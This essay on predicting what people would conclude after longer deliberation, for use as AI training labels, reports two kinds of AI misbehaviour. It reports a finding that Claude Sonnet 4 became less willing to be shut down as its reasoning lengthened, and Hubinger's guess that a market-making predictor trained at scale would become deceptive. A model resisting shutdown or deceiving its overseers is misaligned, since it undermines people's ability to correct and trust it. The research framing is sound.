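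Mlodozeniec and Frei address this problem by reporting the whole range of forecasts from curves that fit nearly as well as the best one. Their program divides the possible parameter values into boxes, calculates the lowest fitting error that any curve in each box could have, and discards boxes that cannot contain a good enough fit. It then splits the remaining boxes and repeats the process until it has reliable upper and lower bounds on the forecast. A developer could do the same for approval rates, but each range would cover only one family of curves. A range for the levelling formula, for example, would leave out the parabola and the harmonic curve.

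According to *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026), uncertainty about the exponent makes forecasts less certain in proportion to the logarithm of their distance from the observed range, and having to estimate the constant adds further uncertainty. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) shows that when the constant is known, errors at either end of the observed range affect the forecast most. For example, with a straight line through the approval rates at k = 0, 1 and 2, an error of 0.025 in the last rate moves the forecast at 17 hours by 0.058, while the same error in the middle rate moves it by only 0.008. The levelling curve's limit, however, is about as sensitive to the middle rate as to the last one.

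Experience can narrow the choice of formula. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) studied small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, and fitted six formulas to their learning curves in ten settings. Four of the formulas had one adjustable number, and the same one of those four fitted best in nine of the ten settings. But a formula that fits the observed data well may still predict badly, and *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) treats describing the data and predicting new results as separate goals. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) chose its formula by how well it predicted larger training runs left out of the fit. Their results fell within the predicted intervals, so extrapolation can succeed over a moderate distance when researchers have larger runs to check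 against.

Some curves also change direction. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) collected learning curves, which show how a program's error changes with the number of training examples, for 28 learning methods on 265 datasets. Most curves fell steadily and flattened out. In the main analysis, which used 72 carefully chosen datasets, about 14 percent departed significantly from this pattern. About 7 percent ended with significantly higher error than at some earlier point, although the test allows up to 5 percent false alarms. The problem was concentrated in a few methods, affecting 1.5 percent of curves for decision trees and 58 percent for one kind of support vector machine. Power-law formulas fitted the curves that changed direction much worse, with typical squared errors more than ten times as large.

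Yan and colleagues note that fitted curves often fail to beat the simple strategy of picking whichever method has the best result so far. That strategy closely resembles the no-change forecast, which in the approval example would predict 55 percent at every longer budget.

The usual constraints on a curve can also make its forecasts too optimistic. *An imputation method for estimating the learning curve in classification problems* (2012) explains this for formulas that never allow error to rise with more data. Chance variation can make the fitted error fall too steeply but can't make it rise, so the mistakes don't cancel out. The levelling curve has a similar asymmetry even without such a constraint. Moving its last point by one standard error in each direction gives limits of 0.53 and 0.80, which average 0.67, above the 0.60 from the exact data.

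Human judgments are likely to be harder to extrapolate than these curves. A scaling study may have a hundred or more training runs, and researchers can repeat a run under the same conditions and score the model on thousands of test questions. The data from the main Ought study were far sparser. A developer with data this sparse could reasonably use a fitted curve to suggest where a longer budget would be worthwhile, but would have little reason to trust the curve's limit as a training label.

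## Asking a trained model for verdicts at budgets it never saw

A developer can make the deliberation budget an input to a network instead of choosing a formula for the curve. The network g takes a case x, a person u and a budget t, and training adjusts it until g(x, u, t) is close to h(x, u, t) wherever someone has collected a judgment. If the observed budgets run from one minute to five days, the developer can enter one year and read off a prediction. Because the network learns from all the cases together, it can use the wording of a claim to predict which way Alice's answer will move, which a curve fitted only to her answers on that claim can't do.

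Only some designs can predict verdicts at a new budget. The main neural model in the Ought study had outputs for fast, medium and slow judgments, and no input for a longer time. Hierarchical regression treated time as a quantity, so the researchers could have used it to predict a verdict after an hour.

Even when the network accepts any budget, its forecast depends on the scale the developer uses to enter the budget. In the earlier example, approval was 40 percent after one minute, 50 percent after four and 55 percent after sixteen. Suppose that beyond sixteen minutes the network continues the straight line through the last two points. Many common networks do eventually follow some straight line far from their training data. The table shows the resulting forecasts on three scales, with approval capped at 100 percent.

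| Budget entered as | Forecast at 17 hours | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| t, in minutes | 100% | 100% |
| The logarithm of t | 70% | 100% |
| 1/t | 57% | 57% |

On the first scale, the network predicts unanimous approval after about two hours. On the last, an infinite budget is represented as zero, which is very close to the 1/16 the network has already seen, so its prediction barely changes. Choosing a scale is therefore much like choosing a curve, which the developer had avoided doing directly.

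A developer can give a language model the budget in words, as in "What would Alice conclude after a year of research?" The model's training text includes accounts of people who spent a year on a question, which may help. But the developer doesn't know how the model relates a year to five days.

### Extrapolated reward

The "extrapolated reward" proposal described earlier is the simplest version of this approach. Its budget is the number of review passes. If r_k(x) is the reward people give answer x on pass k, the model has to use the rewards from the first few passes to predict the limit of r_k(x) as k grows.

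Suppose raters approve of a hundred research summaries on the first pass. On the second, they look up the sources and mark down twenty summaries that cite invented papers. On the third, they redo the calculations and mark down ten more. A model trained on these verdicts could learn to give low scores to invented papers and wrong calculations. It could also learn that each more careful pass exposes a new kind of fault, and lower its scores for faults nobody has looked for yet, such as an experiment that could never have supported its conclusion. Both fit the three passes equally well, but only the more general lesson would help the model predict the raters' verdicts on a tenth pass.

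When later passes cover different answers, which the writer allows, the training data contain no change in reward for the same answer. If reviewers choose suspicious answers for the second pass, the model may also learn the effect of that selection as if it were the effect of more thought.

### Market making

Evan Hubinger's proposal, *AI safety via market making* (2020), uses arguments instead of hours. One model, M, predicts what a human, H, will eventually think about a question. A second model, Adv, looks for arguments that will change M's prediction. For a yes-or-no question, the procedure is:

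1. M predicts the probability that H will finally give to "yes".
2. Adv writes an argument intended to move that prediction as far as possible.
3. M predicts again in light of the argument, and Adv writes another.
4. Once M's predictions stop changing, H gives a final estimate based on all the arguments.

Training moves each of M's predictions toward H's final estimate and rewards Adv for how far its arguments shift the predictions. The developer then keeps M and discards Adv.

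The name comes from prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay out if some event happens. M sets the price, and Adv is a trader who can influence the event. If the price is stable, Adv has no argument left that would move it much, so Hubinger treats the price as an estimate of what H would believe after hearing every possible argument. He calls this a sort of reflective equilibrium, and it is close to the limit verdict. However, two further arguments might still persuade H together, even if neither would alone.

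Hubinger wants each model to consider only the current step, because Adv could otherwise get more reward by releasing its information a little at a time. He would also let Adv question saved copies of itself, so that a later argument can expose an earlier lie. He accepts that H might still find some false arguments more convincing than any true one.

During training, H's view has to settle in a reasonable time. One reader suggested discarding questions where it doesn't, and asked whether M would still predict H's settled view on questions that might take orders of magnitude longer than any in training, such as whether to join an AI-based system of government. Hubinger replied that he couldn't really say, because the answer depends on empirical facts about neural networks that researchers don't yet know.

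He guessed that M would become deceptive if developers simply scaled up current methods. If it didn't, he expected it to pursue some odd proxy for H's view. If M did report H's view after some number of steps, he doubted that it would use a fixed cutoff, and guessed that it would report something like an average of H's views over exponentially distributed numbers of steps. Suppose that distribution has a mean of 1,000 steps. On a training question that settles in three steps, 99.7 percent of the weight falls on H's settled view, so M looks almost perfect. But if a question takes 5,000 steps to settle, more than 99 percent of the weight falls on views that H would later abandon.

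Experiments have not yet resolved this. Holmes's *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* showed that openly available language models can play the roles, but it left out the training steps. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) ran full cycles of market making with language models. It aimed for oversight without continuous human judging, so it provides little evidence about how people's views settle.

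### Rules that fit the same judgments

Suppose Alice trusts one newspaper too much. As she reads its coverage of a claim, the probability she assigns to the claim rises from 50 percent after five minutes to 60 percent after five hours and 70 percent after five days. At least three rules fit these answers but give different verdicts for a year of deliberation.

| Rule | 5 minutes | 5 hours | 5 days | 1 year |
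|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy Alice, including her errors | 50% | 60% | 70% | 85% |
| Treat every longer budget as five days | 50% | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| Predict what reflection would find | 50% | 60% | 70% | 20% |

Under the copying rule, Alice keeps reading the same newspaper and grows more confident, while under the reflection rule she discovers that it is unreliable. The correct forecast depends on whether she would ever question the newspaper. If she wouldn't, her true one-year verdict is 85 percent, although a developer who wants her idealized verdict might still prefer 20 percent. Her judgments within five days aren't enough to tell the rules apart, much as behaviour alone isn't enough to tell people's values from their mistakes.

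When raters make the same error at every observed budget, the model scores better in training by reproducing it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) repeats a warning that a strong model may imitate its supervisor's errors if they are easy to learn. Collecting more labels tends to average out random slips, but not consistent errors such as misplaced trust in a newspaper.

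A model is more likely to treat a one-year budget like a five-day budget if judgments barely change near the longest observed budget. The fast and slow judgments in the Ought study were so similar that a model could have ignored the budget and lost little accuracy. Entering the budget as 1/t also makes a model more likely to treat a year like five days.

The reflection rule requires knowledge that Alice's labels don't contain, but pretraining might supply it. A language model's pretraining text may include reports of the newspaper's retractions. It may also show how people change their minds, for example in reports of deliberative polls, where *DeliberationBench* notes that substantial net changes in opinion are not uncommon. But the model may not use this knowledge to predict Alice's verdicts. It is more likely to do so if the training data include other cases in which she discovered within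 five days that a source was unreliable. A developer could therefore look for cases in which raters overturned their earlier judgments, and make sure the training data include such reversals at several budgets.

Pretraining can also produce a limit that has little to do with people. Jang and colleagues simulated groups of Korean citizens who began unanimously on one side of a policy question, evenly split, or unanimously on the other. On six of seven questions, the groups ended up close together wherever they had started, as a limit verdict requires. But they moved toward the side that most simulated citizens had favoured before any discussion, and those initial opinions differed from real survey results by an average of 29 percentage points. The endpoint may simply have been the language model's default opinion. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026), which used data from an American deliberative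 poll, also found systematic biases in simulated opinions.

### Training on easy problems

In market making, M has to learn from questions people settle quickly and then handle questions they settle slowly. Experiments that train models on easy problems and test them on hard ones are fairly similar to this, but their results conflict.

In 2024, Hase and colleagues found that training on easy data worked almost as well on hard problems as training on hard data, and Sun and colleagues found that training only on easy tasks could work better than training on all tasks. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), Kordi, Nayak and colleagues argue that such studies may have overestimated how well models generalize from easy to hard problems, because they used only two or three levels of difficulty and relied on human ideas of what is hard.

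Kordi and colleagues used the past answers of thousands of language models to rank the questions in six datasets by difficulty. They divided each dataset into ten levels and trained seven models on one level at a time. Training helped most on neighbouring levels and less as the gap widened. Across large gaps, it sometimes made a model less accurate. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions, a model trained on the easiest tenth did well on the next few levels but quickly got worse in the harder half.

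The training method may explain part of the conflict. Kordi and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on easy problems improved results on harder ones with every method except plain supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own successful attempts, produced the largest improvement.

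These experiments are less informative about giving a model a longer budget than any used in training. They test models on new, harder questions whose labels are still the correct answers, whereas lengthening the budget keeps the question the same and may change its label. The problems that are hard for models also often differ from those that are hard for people. Most of the human measures of difficulty that Kordi and colleagues checked had little or no correlation with their rankings of difficulty for models, and the highest correlation was 0.56.

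### Training on a weaker model's labels

A capable model might also learn to do better than the hurried raters who label its training data. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2023, with small models in place of the raters. They trained a small model on correct labels for half of a dataset and had it label the other half. They then trained a larger model on the small model's labels and compared it with a copy trained on correct labels.

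Jan Leike, who worked on the experiment, said in a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), that the larger model did better than its small supervisor on a range of language tasks, even when it had used about 10,000 times as much computing power in pretraining. But there was little improvement on reward modelling, the task that matters most here. Leike considered this some evidence that ordinary human feedback will stop working well once models surpass their raters. He cautioned that the comparison is an analogy, because people differ from small models.

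*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that even the successes can be fragile. The researchers trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on labels from smaller supervisors with 1 to 1.7 billion. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, training on one dataset and testing on the others in its group. In one case, the larger model beat its supervisor by 1.48 percentage points on the dataset it had trained on, but by only 0.52 on another harmlessness dataset. In other cases, the larger model did worse than its supervisor on the new data.

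Le and colleagues suspect that training on weak labels can damage useful knowledge from pretraining. To prevent this, they penalize the larger model when its internal activity drifts too far from that of the original pretrained model. In one comparison, this raised the larger model's improvement over its supervisor on a new dataset from 0.60 to 4.41 points. The method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but one model still finished 2.61 points below its supervisor on new data. If their explanation is right, training too heavily on fast judgments could weaken the knowledge a model needs to predict what people would conclude after reflection.

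This setup resembles extrapolation in one important way, since the larger model never sees the labels it is supposed to match. But its supervisor gives only one judgment per case, so the data contain no examples of judgments changing with more thought. The target is also the correct answer, whereas Alice's judgment may still be wrong after a year. The difference between the two models may also be unlike the difference between a hurried person and a careful one. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), for example, the weak and strong models differed only in size. A forum commenter suggested having a child label the training cases, then checking whether the model gives any weight to an adult's answers where the child and adult disagree.

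### Inferring values from choices

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested which of two rules a language model adopts when both fit every example it has seen. A prompt showed the model 4, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user. In one set, the user always chose an assistant that avoided harm and used formal language over one that put justice first and used informal language. The model then had to predict which assistant the user would choose when the harm-avoiding one used informal language and the justice-first one used formal language.

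On average, the nine models followed the underlying value in 30 percent of cases and the style in the rest. Every model followed the value less than half the time. Larger models followed it slightly less often than smaller ones overall. Explicitly telling the models to follow the value raised the rate somewhat, but it stayed below half.

This is some of the most relevant evidence for choosing between rival rules. The researchers define deep values partly as what people want to want on reflection, so a model that follows style instead could easily miss how reflection would change a judgment. But the models saw the examples in their prompts, and training on thousands of judgments might have a different effect. The choices also didn't involve any passage of time. A developer with judgments at several budgets might find that style matters less to raters as they think longer, and these models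 didn't have that clue.

It is also unclear how well people would do if they had to infer the user's preferred value from past choices. Participants who were told the value predicted the matching choice 91 percent of the time, which shows only that the descriptions were clear. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are also much less capable than current ones.

### Using longer reasoning in place of longer reflection

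Another way to ask for a slow verdict is to let a language model reason for longer and treat its conclusion as the one a person would reach with more time. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) supports the comparison by modelling human deliberation as a long chain of written reasoning. If the comparison were right, a developer could extend the deliberation budget by giving the model more computing power.

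However, more reasoning doesn't always improve a model's answers. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) presents tasks on which accuracy fell as reasoning grew longer. In one, a person has an apple and an orange, and a friend's riddle gives a 61 percent probability that they are particular varieties. The question is how many fruits the person has. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 became less accurate with longer reasoning because they kept trying to use the irrelevant probability.

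Longer reasoning also changed some answers to questions with no agreed correct answer. The share of Claude Sonnet 4's responses that expressed willingness to be turned off fell from 60 to 47 percent as its reasoning lengthened. A model's verdict after long reasoning may therefore reflect distraction or the model's own tendencies rather than what a person would think. We can't infer from these results how common this problem is, because most models' answers to the safety questions were stable and the researchers designed the other tasks to expose failures.

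People and models also differ in when they keep working on a problem. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) found that models wrote more on the visual puzzles that took people longer. But on any given puzzle, people's successful attempts were longer than their failed ones, while the reverse was true for models. A long attempt was often a sign that a person was making progress or that a model was stuck. A developer therefore can't assume that twice as much model reasoning corresponds to twice as much human thought.

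### A test with the time limit in the prompt

*Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) came close to testing a budget input directly. It started from an earlier experiment in which people judged whether someone had broken a rule, such as a ban on shoes meant to keep a floor clean. Someone who walks in wearing brand-new shoes violates the rule's wording but not its purpose, and someone who walks in with filthy bare feet does the reverse. People who had to answer within four seconds gave more weight to purpose, and less to wording, than people who had to wait fifteen seconds.

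Nunes and colleagues gave language models the same cases, with a reminder that they had four seconds to answer or had to reflect for fifteen. The reminder had no significant effect on GPT-4o or Llama 3.2, but Gemini Pro 1.5 and Claude 3 Opus matched part of the human pattern. When someone broke only the wording of a rule, the share of Gemini's answers that called it a violation rose from 54 percent with the four-second reminder to 70 percent with the fifteen-second one, and Claude's rose from 89 to 98 percent. When someone defeated only the rule's purpose, Gemini's answers barely changed and Claude's moved in the opposite direction from people's. Among newer models, smaller ones tended to follow the human pattern more closely, but the effect depended heavily on how the instructions were phrased.

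The researchers argue that it can be a sign of competence when a model ignores the reminder, because the reminder doesn't change how long the model has, but it is a failure for a developer who wants to predict what people say after four seconds. The experiment didn't test extrapolation. Researchers had already collected human judgments at both time limits, the models received no training on them, and some models may have been exposed to the published results.

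Nunes and colleagues also varied how much reasoning the models did, which changes their actual budget. This had no detectable effect on most models' judgments. But GPT-oss and Claude Sonnet 5 gave more weight to purpose as they reasoned more, the opposite of what people did when they had longer to think.

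## When the observed budgets leave the longer verdict open

In the newspaper example, three rules fitted all of Alice's judgments up to five days but predicted very different verdicts after a year. A developer can choose between these rules only by assuming something about how her observed judgments relate to her later ones. Doctors and economists need a similar assumption whenever they predict an outcome they can't wait for, and their experience shows how it can fail.

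### The sufficiency assumption

A developer can safely predict a later verdict from the observed judgments alone if two things are true:

1. Among cases with the same judgments at the observed budgets, nothing else about the case helps to predict the verdict at the target budget.
2. The relation between those judgments and the verdict is the same for new cases as for the cases the developer learned it from.

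The *sufficiency assumption* has two parts. If s is the list of observed judgments of case x and y is the later verdict, the first part requires Pr(y | s, x) = Pr(y | s), and the second requires Pr(y | s) to be the same in old and new cases.

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a version of the first part for medicine. Researchers testing a cancer drug may measure tumours because deaths take years to accumulate. Prentice would accept the tumour measurements as a substitute only if patients with the same tumour history had the same death rate whichever treatment they received. The measurements would fail this test for a drug with life-threatening side effects, because it could kill patients without affecting their tumours. Whether a substitute is acceptable also depends on the treatments being compared. Blood pressure might be an acceptable substitute for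 heart disease in a trial of blood pressure drugs, but probably not in a trial of drugs that lower cholesterol.

Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding measurements that meet his standard. He cited a large trial in which the treated and control groups differed in blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol but did not show the expected difference in deaths from coronary heart disease.

In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) added the second part, comparability, which researchers had rarely stated. Their method combines an experiment that records who received a treatment and their short-term results with historical data that link short-term results to long-term ones. They tested it on a job-training program in California by setting aside Riverside's long-term results and predicting them with data from three other places. With six quarters of records on employment,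 earnings and public aid, they estimated an effect close to the one measured over nine years.

The method did less well in an analysis of nine long-running randomized trials in development economics, where it underestimated positive long-term effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average. The researchers found no sign that the bias was smaller where the model predicted long-term outcomes more accurately in the historical data. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), which applies the method to customer retention and revenue, calls comparability "a very strong assumption that is often not exactly true".

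Athey and colleagues illustrate one kind of failure with online advertising. If the historical data come from informative advertisements, people who click are more likely to buy. A forecast based on those data is much too high for a clickbait advertisement, which gets many clicks but few sales. Similarly, a developer might use one model's answers to learn how quick approval relates to careful approval, then apply that relation to a newer model that writes more persuasively. Athey and colleagues suggest also measuring how long people spend on the website. A developer could record which sources raters opened and what reasons they gave.

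Researchers can test the first part of the assumption if they have data on the treatment, the short-term results and the long-term outcome for the same people. Athey and colleagues proved that with only the experiment and the historical data, their assumptions jointly have "no testable implications", so no result could count against them.

If nobody has deliberated for more than five days, a developer who wants a one-year verdict has no historical data linking five-day judgments to one-year ones. The developer has to extrapolate from the relation between judgments at shorter budgets, which works only if that relation stays the same across budgets as well as across cases.

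### Identical judgments with different verdicts

In Evans's imaginary table, Alice's answer on Keynesian economics stays at 50 percent for nine minutes and ends at 20. Suppose we add the claim that a coin tossed unobserved last year landed heads. Alice would give this 50 percent at every budget. A predictor that is given only her first nine minutes has to make the same forecast for both claims. If the two kinds of claim are equally common, its best forecast is 35 percent, which is 15 points off in each case. Collecting more claims of both kinds wouldn't reduce this error.

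If the model is also given the wording of the claims, the first part of the assumption becomes more plausible, because it then requires only that nothing matters beyond the judgments and the wording. But the model still has to learn that further thought tends to change opinions about economics but not about coin tosses. If nobody has supplied slow verdicts, it can learn this only from pretraining.

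A feature of a case can also improve a forecast of the later score even when it affects that score only through the quick one. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) gives a formula that we can apply to ratings. Suppose a research summary gets a quick score of one point for polish plus one point for soundness, and its later score adds another point if it is sound. A polished but unsound summary and a plain but sound one both get a quick score of 1, but the first gets a later score of 1 and the second gets 2. Knowing whether a summary is polished improves the forecast because it helps show where the quick score came from. A model that used only quick scores would overrate the polished summary and underrate the plain one.

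A change can increase people's short-term engagement but make them less likely to stay in the long run, an extreme case that *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) calls the surrogate paradox.

Such failures are hard to detect even when some long-term results are available. Chen examined an email-marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, in which the forecast based on short-term results was off by about 25 percent. Its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the right answer only 7 percent of the time. A diagnostic test that compared this forecast with a more robust estimate detected the problem in only 11 percent of trials. The same kind of test detected the problem in an experiment with 14 million users. But the robust estimate requires some long-term results, so a developer with no verdicts at the target budget can't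 run the test.

### Flaws that take time to find

Suppose an answer contains a decisive flaw, and raters who find it withdraw their approval. Whether judgments made on short budgets can reveal the flaw depends on how raters find it.

If raters find the flaw at a constant rate of one discovery per 100 hours of work, someone who works for an hour has about a 1 percent chance of finding it. If 400 people work an hour each, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − e^(−400/100), or 98 percent. But on average only four will find it, so approval falls by about a percentage point, which is too little to notice among 400 judgments. The developer has to read the raters' reasons to learn about the flaw.

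If finding the flaw instead takes 100 consecutive hours of building an understanding of the subject, none of the 400 will find it, and neither would 40,000. Their judgments will look exactly like judgments of a flawless answer. Refereeing a long proof may sometimes be like this, since the referee may have to learn the author's methods before the weak step looks suspicious.

The second row of the table is an intermediate case, in which the chance of finding the flaw in the next hour grows in proportion to the hours already worked. One person has a 63 percent chance of finding it within 100 hours, the same as under the constant rate.

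| How people find the flaw | 400 people, 1 hour each | 4 people, 100 hours each |
|---|---|---|
| At a constant rate | 98% | 98% |
| At a rate that grows with hours worked | 4% | 98% |
| Only after 100 consecutive hours | 0% | 100% |

Both plans take 400 hours, and the longer stretches do at least as well in every row. But the longer stretches produce only four judgments, far too few to estimate an approval rate.

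A *change of regime* is a point after which people form their judgments differently, so earlier trends no longer apply. In the last row, it comes at hour 100. It might come when Alice begins to question her newspaper, or when a rater who has been reading other people's analyses starts to redo the calculations. Approval may be steady until then. Both a fitted curve and the no-change forecast would miss the change.

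### Ten minutes or a thousand days

In a 2019 online forum exchange about the same problem, one participant imagined a model that gives the answer an average person would reach after ten minutes of thought, and that lets the user change the thinking time. The participant asked whether setting it to 1,000 days would be any more dangerous than running the model many times for ten minutes each. Using many short runs is an example of factored cognition, which means breaking a large question into small ones that can be answered separately.

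According to one reply, the difference would be small if people naturally think in this piecemeal way. If they don't, a thousand days of continuous thought might be very different from ten-minute stretches chained together, and much harder for a model to learn. The questioner answered that the model might simulate a brain one step at a time, in which case a thousand days would require more steps than ten minutes, but the same kind of step.

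The reply to this was that training has to teach the model the right rule for each step. A model with a suitable design that learns to multiply small numbers can also multiply large ones, because the same operations repeat. But a model that only approximates a curve with straight pieces is reliable only near its data. For example, a straight line that matches x³ at 1 and 2 gives 64 at x = 10 instead of 1,000. A person who thinks for long enough may enter mental states that never occur in the first ten minutes, so ten-minute answers wouldn't show the model what happens next.

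The participants left this as an empirical question. The questioner restated it as finding the shortest period of thought that includes everything important that happens in 1,000 days. But long research also adds information from outside. A perfect simulation of Alice's brain couldn't predict her verdict on Romney's claim without the information in the budget documents.

Christiano's considered judgment depends on the same question. It works well if people can divide long reflection into pieces of a few days, as they can in chess. It would have trouble with a flaw that takes a month of accumulated understanding to notice, unless people can write that understanding down for the next person.

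### Ranges from weaker assumptions

A developer who doesn't know which curve is right can assume less and report a range. In the earlier example, approval reached 0.55 at sixteen minutes, after rising by 0.05 over the last fourfold increase in time. Suppose that each further rise is at most r times the one before. All the remaining rises then add up to at most

0.05(r + r² + r³ + …) = 0.05r/(1 − r),

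which is 0.05 if r is a half and 0.20 if r is four fifths. The table gives the resulting ranges for the limit, if approval has one.

| Assumption | Lowest limit | Highest limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Approval never falls | 0.55 | 1 |
| Approval never falls, and each rise is at least a fifth smaller than the last | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Approval never falls, and each rise is at least half as small again | 0.55 | 0.60 |

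In the last row, each rise is at most half the previous one. Assuming that approval never falls rules out the discovery of a decisive flaw, which is the possibility that matters most. If approval can move in either direction, but each change is at most half the previous one, the range is 0.50 to 0.60. If each change can be up to four fifths of the previous one, the range widens to 0.35 to 0.75.

The developer can't confirm these assumptions from the three observed points, and even several longer budgets might not be enough. For example, the harmonic curve, whose limit is 1, satisfies the four-fifths rule up to 17 hours and first fails it at 68 hours.

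Sampling error widens the ranges further. With 400 independent judgments at each budget, the standard error is about 0.06 for the upper limit of 0.60 and about 0.16 for the upper limit of 0.75.

A wide range can still settle a practical question. If the developer only needs to know whether most raters would eventually approve, it is enough to assume that approval never falls, since it has already reached 55 percent. The developer should then look for hidden flaws that could lower approval, and needn't worry about how quickly the rises shrink. If the answer needs 70 percent approval, that speed matters too, because the limit could pass 70 percent under the four-fifths rule but not if each rise is half the one before.

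### Separating values from errors

Besides predicting what people would say after more thought, a developer who wants the idealized verdict has to decide which parts of a person's judgments reflect values and which reflect mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone isn't enough to tell the two apart, even with a preference for simple explanations.

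They describe a person by a reward function R, which measures how much the person values each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour π, so p(R) = π. The planner includes all the person's biases. Even an observer who knows π completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, can't determine R from π alone, because for any R there is a planner that ignores R and produces π anyway.

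Scientists usually deal with this sort of problem by choosing the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both p and R. Several absurd explanations are close to the shortest possible, because each needs only a few instructions beyond a description of the behaviour itself:

- the person values nothing and just happens to behave this way
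- the person values exactly what they do and always chooses perfectly
- the person values the opposite of what they do and always chooses the worst option.

They also showed that any sensible explanation has a counterpart of about the same length, with the person's values reversed and the planner reversed to match. Suppose Alice opposes legal kidney sales after a minute and supports them after a week. The week may have brought her closer to her values or led her away from them. Her behaviour fits both explanations, and simplicity doesn't favour either.

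The further claim that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones is only a conjecture. The main argument for it is that a realistic account of human bias needs a lot of detail. For example, it would have to specify how strongly irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

One could object that Armstrong and Mindermann chose the wrong measure of simplicity. Their result does depend on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest, but this would build the desired answer into the language. They considered counting a program's running time as well as its length, and found that absurd explanations still did well. Requiring p and R to be about equally complex would exclude the three absurd explanations in the list, but they expected others to meet this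 requirement.

Another reply is to look at how a person reaches a decision. Suppose a poker player calls a bet. She might want the money and think she has the better hand, or she might want to flatter her opponent by losing to him and think he has the better hand. If she were a computer program, an observer could tell which from her code, but only by knowing what its variables stood for. Working that out is much harder with a brain.

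Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational. They didn't think this made the problem hopeless. People often agree about one another's mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions. They described as promising an early attempt in which a program starts by assuming that a person is rational apart from random errors, then adjusts to the person's systematic errors.

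Their result doesn't prevent anyone from predicting what Alice would say after a year under stated conditions. That prediction is about her behaviour, and waiting a year would test it. To treat her one-year verdict as what she really values, the developer also needs the normative assumption that judgments made with more time and information are closer to a person's values. That assumption rules out the reversed explanation and seems reasonable in most cases. But the altruist in Carlsmith's example, who would become an egoist if he read a certain novel, has good reason to reject it for some courses of reflection, and collecting more judgments wouldn't show that he was wrong.

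### When an extrapolation only restates its assumptions

A forecast of approval at 64 minutes has ordinary empirical uncertainty. If approval doesn't fall, it will be at most 0.575 under the halving rule and at most 0.59 under the four-fifths rule, so the choice between the rules hardly matters. If the developer suspects that approval might fall, they can pay for some 64-minute judgments to check.

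A forecast of the limit, by contrast, would still depend on the assumed rule even with unlimited judgments at one, four and sixteen minutes. The upper limit would be 0.60 under one rule and 0.75 under the other. A developer who reports a limit of at most 0.60 gets that figure mostly from assuming that rises halve. To check for this, the developer can compute the forecast under several assumptions that fit the data, then consider whether the forecasts would still disagree by about as much with a hundred times as many judgments at the same budgets. If they would, the answer comes from the choice of assumption.

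Evidence from similar cases can justify an assumption that can't be tested with the data at hand. Athey and colleagues propose building a "library" that records, for many past studies, which short-term results were enough to predict the long-term ones. A library for judgments could record how long people needed on each kind of question before their verdicts stopped changing. If verdicts on twenty sets of claims about public records had all settled within five hours and then stayed the same for a month, a developer would have good reason to expect the same of a similar set. No such library seems to exist yet, and it could only cover deliberation budgets that someone had already tried.

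## Testing the prediction and using it in training

A developer with judgments at several budgets can check an extrapolation by hiding the longest ones and trying to predict them. This is a *backtest*. Suppose people have read 400 research summaries and approved or rejected each one after 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 minutes. To run the backtest, the developer:

1. removes all the 256-minute verdicts from the training data
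2. trains the model on the judgments up to 64 minutes, then has it predict the 256-minute verdicts
3. compares its accuracy with that of the no-change forecast, which repeats each 64-minute verdict
4. scores the cases whose verdict flipped after 64 minutes separately from the rest
5. repeats the test with nothing longer than 16 minutes visible, and then with nothing longer than 4 minutes.

The developer has to keep every 256-minute verdict out of the training data, including those on cases outside the test. If some remain, as the slow judgments did in the Ought study, the model can learn from them and no longer has to extrapolate.

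Each step ahead is a fourfold increase in time. The table gives invented results for a model that does well overall but misses most of the flips.

| Steps ahead | Longest visible budget | No-change forecast correct | Model correct | Verdicts that flipped | Flips the model predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 min | 360 (90%) | 368 (92%) | 40 | 12 |
| 2 | 16 min | 328 (82%) | 333 (83%) | 72 | 13 |
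| 3 | 4 min | 280 (70%) | 276 (69%) | 120 | 12 |

The model is right 92 percent of the time when predicting one step ahead, which beats the no-change forecast, but it misses 28 of the 40 flips. Predicting slow verdicts is useful only for the flips, because in the other 360 cases the developer could have used the 64-minute verdict. False alarms also matter, since a model that always predicted a flip would catch all 40. This model wrongly predicts 4 flips one step ahead. Three steps ahead, it wrongly predicts 16 flips and catches 12, so it does worse than the no-change forecast.

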